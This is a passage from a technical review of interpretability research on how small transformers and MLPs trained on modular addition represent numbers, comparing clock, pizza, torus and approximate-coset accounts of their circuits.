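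Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' test, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others formed lines or more complicated curves, which the paper doesn't explain. The test may be too strict because it requires each of the embedding's four main directions of variation to be almost a pure wave. If two frequencies are about equally strong, these directions can mix them, and a network that uses only waves would fail it.

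### Whether the clock and the pizza are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two different circuits. They collect all the neurons of one frequency and look at their inputs together, before the ReLU. Each neuron's input is approximately

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. The pairs (a, b) then form a flat disc, as in the pizza description. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on each of the four waves separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle of added angles that the clock description implies.

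Researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59: transformers with trained attention, transformers with constant attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. In the first three types, the two phases were nearly always close together, and the distributions for the two kinds of transformer were almost indistinguishable. The MLPs that concatenate the embeddings had independent phases and formed a torus. The clock network published by Zhong and colleagues also contained a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance.

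This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer have similar first layers, but what happens after those layers is unclear. If neurons without biases receive only points on a disc, their outputs are proportional to each point's distance from the centre, which produces exactly the pizza's factor. But when Zhong and colleagues isolated circles in their clock network, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b, so something else must contribute there, such as biases or the products that attention forms.

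The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which were trained modulo 31, had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule. Adding pizza terms to the cosine formula explained almost no further variance. The torus may explain these results, because the networks have separate weights for a and b, like the MLPs that join the embeddings.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks learn either one universal shape, the torus, or a linear projection of it, such as the disc. Much of this follows from how they describe a neuron. Any sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency is a linear function of the four waves that define the torus, so the neurons' inputs, taken together, must be a projection of it. The experimental findings are that real neurons fit this description and that their phases are either nearly equal or independent.

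### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes all these networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, and only one number lies in all the cosets. A prime modulus has no such cosets, so the paper replaces them with approximate ones.

An approximate coset is a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle of some frequency. For frequency 14 modulo 113, neighbours on the circle differ by 8, so 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 form an approximate coset around 20. The abstract algorithm then has three steps:

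1. Take a number of random frequencies that grows in proportion to log n, where n is the modulus.
2. For each frequency, use neurons that respond when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset.
3. Add up their contributions to the logits, so that the answer that belongs to all the active approximate cosets wins.

Under this account, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the second step. The paper tested the account on MLPs and on transformers with trained or constant attention, each with one to four layers. In the first layer of every network, the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b fitted nearly every neuron well. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% over much of the range of training settings. This worked in every layer of the MLPs, but transformers also needed waves in a + b from the second layer on. The number of frequencies grew roughly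 as the logarithm of the modulus in both kinds of transformer and in MLPs with trained embeddings.

The paper's theorem that neurons activate only on approximate cosets, or in later layers on combinations of them, adds little to the finding that each neuron has one frequency. Once the neurons are known to be waves, the claim about approximate cosets could hardly be false, because a wave is positive on half of its circle, and half a circle of numbers is an approximate coset. The definition of an approximate coset even allows runs of numbers that go all the way round the circle.

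That finding wasn't guaranteed, since Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay doesn't have to settle on one frequency. Some neurons in the networks behind the finding also don't fit it perfectly. In narrow networks, many neurons have a weaker second frequency, and in very wide ones, a few have waves at half a whole-number frequency.

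The claim that the number of frequencies grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus failed for one type of network. MLPs with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learn all the frequencies, so the number grows in proportion to the modulus itself. Adding either a trained embedding or another hidden layer sharply reduced the number. Both changes add a weight matrix, which fits the earlier calculation that weight decay favours small sets of frequencies in networks with three matrices, but the paper leaves the cause open.

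For addition, the abstract algorithm correctly predicts that a network with a trained embedding will have neurons with one frequency each and will need only a few frequencies. It can't predict which wrong answer will rank second, which frequency we would have to remove to damage the network, or whether pairs of opposite numbers will be difficult, because all of these can differ between networks that implement the same algorithm.

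The paper also conjectures that networks trained on any finite group learn cosets or approximate cosets. Testing this requires a definition of neighbouring elements. In a cyclic group, the frequency determines which numbers are neighbours, but in other groups this depends on which elements count as a single step. If researchers could choose the steps after seeing the network, almost any set of elements might qualify as an approximate coset, so they would have to choose them in advance. The dicyclic group of 104 elements would be a demanding test, because the exact coset account can't describe neurons confined to most of its quaternionic irreps.
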